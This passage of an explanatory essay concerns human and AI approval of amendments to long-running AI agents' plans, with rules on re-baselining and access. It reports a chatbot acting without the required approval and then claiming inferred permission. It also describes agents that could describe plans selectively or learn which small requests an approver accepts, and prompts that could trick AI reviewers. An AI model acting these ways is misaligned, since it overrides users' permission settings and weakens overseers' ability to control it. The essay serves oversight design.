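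These studies support sending fewer approval requests and describing effects in plain language. None of them tested whether people make better decisions when they can see the original plan. One way to send fewer requests is to let one approval cover all the steps needed to carry out a decision. Zhou and Zhang point out that a new tool call doesn't need a new approval if it stays within the scope of a decision the user has already made.

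### What an amendment request should contain

The table shows what the head of operations could receive with the tenth amendment. The details of the systems are invented.

| Item | Tenth amendment | Basis for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Change from the current plan | $1,600 more (8%) and 1 more system | Needed to judge the amendment itself |
| Change from the original plan | $11,600 more (116%) and 6 more systems | Arithmetic, with no test on approvers |
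| What the new access allows | The agent could alter or delete messages in the customer e-mail archive | Reports of prompts that hid their effects |
| Reasons for earlier changes | Duplicate entries (six amendments), missing addresses (three) | Argument |
| Likely final cost | $21,600, or $25,200 if two similar amendments follow | Argument |
| Access the agent no longer uses | Billing system, idle for three weeks | Incidents in which old permissions caused harm |

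Listing the reasons for earlier changes keeps the head of operations from reopening questions she has settled. It can also reveal a common cause. If duplicate entries explain six of the nine earlier amendments, she should ask the agent to count all the remaining duplicates before approving another increase. She doesn't have to recheck an old reason unless the facts behind it have changed. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), a proposal for overseeing long-running agents, similarly reuses a completed review as long as its evidence stays the same.

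The software should calculate the differences from stored copies of the plan, and the agent should supply only the reasons for the changes. An agent that describes the original plan from memory may get it wrong, and one that has learned to win approval may describe it selectively.

Unused access belongs in the request because the approver is already thinking about permissions, and withdrawing one takes little effort. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) goes further by proposing that a person authorise each increase in an agent's autonomy from a readable description of the difference, but that reductions need no authorisation. A company could apply this rule to access, letting the agent give up the billing system as soon as it finished there. The company should not apply the rule to what the plan delivers, because the agent could then drop a fifth of the customers without asking.

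Temporary permissions should end on a fixed date unless someone renews them.

### Who may re-baseline, and when

Some plans change so much that their original baseline stops being useful. If the company buys a rival and doubles its customers, the head of operations will learn very little from a warning that the cost is 116% over the original. She needs a new working baseline, but a careless reset would hide the growth that the comparison is meant to reveal.

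Neither the agent nor a contractor who runs it should ever re-baseline the agent's plan. The head of operations shouldn't do it alone if the comparison also checks her own approvals. The decision should go to whoever has the authority to approve a new plan of that size. US Department of Defense guidance separates the roles in this way. When a programme departs from its baseline, its manager has 30 days to explain the reason and the remedy to a more senior official. Within 90 days, the programme must be back within its limits, have an approved new baseline or have gone through a higher-level review of the manager's proposed changes.

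There are three good grounds for re-baselining:

- The original contained a factual error that would have changed the first decision.
- The organisation has changed what it wants the plan to achieve.
- Outside conditions have changed in a way that is likely to last.

An overrun alone does not justify a new baseline. A simple check is whether the reason can be given without mentioning how far the plan has gone over. "We now have twice as many customers" passes, but "the warnings no longer mean anything" doesn't. The approver should carry out the whole-plan test before setting the new baseline, because all later changes will be judged against that baseline.

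The reset should also cover only what the reason justifies. Under the Department of Defense's guidance, a new baseline may change only the limits that the programme has breached. Similarly, having twice as many customers may justify spending more to move their records, but it doesn't explain why the agent needs access to 9 systems instead of 3. The cost baseline could rise to $20,000 while the access baseline stayed the same.

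The first version should remain visible beside the new one. Otherwise, a series of resets could hide a large total change just as a series of amendments can, and a new head of operations might not know that any resets had happened. The evidence for this comes from the defence programmes that re-baselined to avoid reporting cost growth. The three grounds and the limits on who may decide rest on argument, and they may be too strict for a small project, where the same person often approves the plan, runs it and pays for it.

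### When the approver is an AI system

An AI approver can read quickly enough to compare every amendment with every earlier version, so the argument that a full comparison takes too long no longer applies. It also may not tire the way people do. In the test that Hyrax describes, Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its performance didn't fall as the session went on.

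Yan's experiment also suggests that the human can be the weaker part of a combined system. The AI reviewer passed all seven out-of-task actions to the user, along with three of the 11 that the task required. The users then approved 46% of the out-of-task actions. However, the reviewer judged only 18 scripted actions, once each, so the results show little about how reliable it would be elsewhere.

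An AI approver that receives only the latest request and the current plan cannot compare the request with the original plan, however consistent it is. It should receive an exact copy of the original rather than its own summary, because language models can introduce errors when they rewrite a document many times. A fixed limit on total change also becomes more important with an AI approver, because an agent that deals with the same approver thousands of times has more chances to learn which small requests it accepts.

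Wang and colleagues, who surveyed the 21 products, give five reasons why people must stay involved in these decisions. One is that text that tricks the agent into a harmful action may also trick the AI reviewing that action. Another is that the reviewer may lack information that nobody has written down. For example, the head of operations might know that her company is about to sell the division whose records the agent is moving. An AI approver that didn't know this could apply the whole-plan test and approve a sensible plan that the company no longer wants.

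The AI approver could reasonably be allowed to refuse any amendment, and to approve those that stay within both limits and add no new kind of access. The AI would send the rest to a person, with the request already filled in. It would not be able to re-baseline or raise its own limits. In the customer-records example, the head of operations would see amendments that added a system or called for a whole-plan test, and the AI would handle the others. This is a proposal, and its success would depend on whether she read those requests more carefully than people now read permission prompts.

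The record should also state who approved each amendment. Michael and Roesner found that Claude's chatbot sometimes took actions set to "Needs approval" without asking the user. In one case it created a draft e-mail, and when they asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their instructions. If an AI has approved nine amendments in this way before the tenth reaches the head of operations, she has never seen the current plan, and the original is the only version she has approved.
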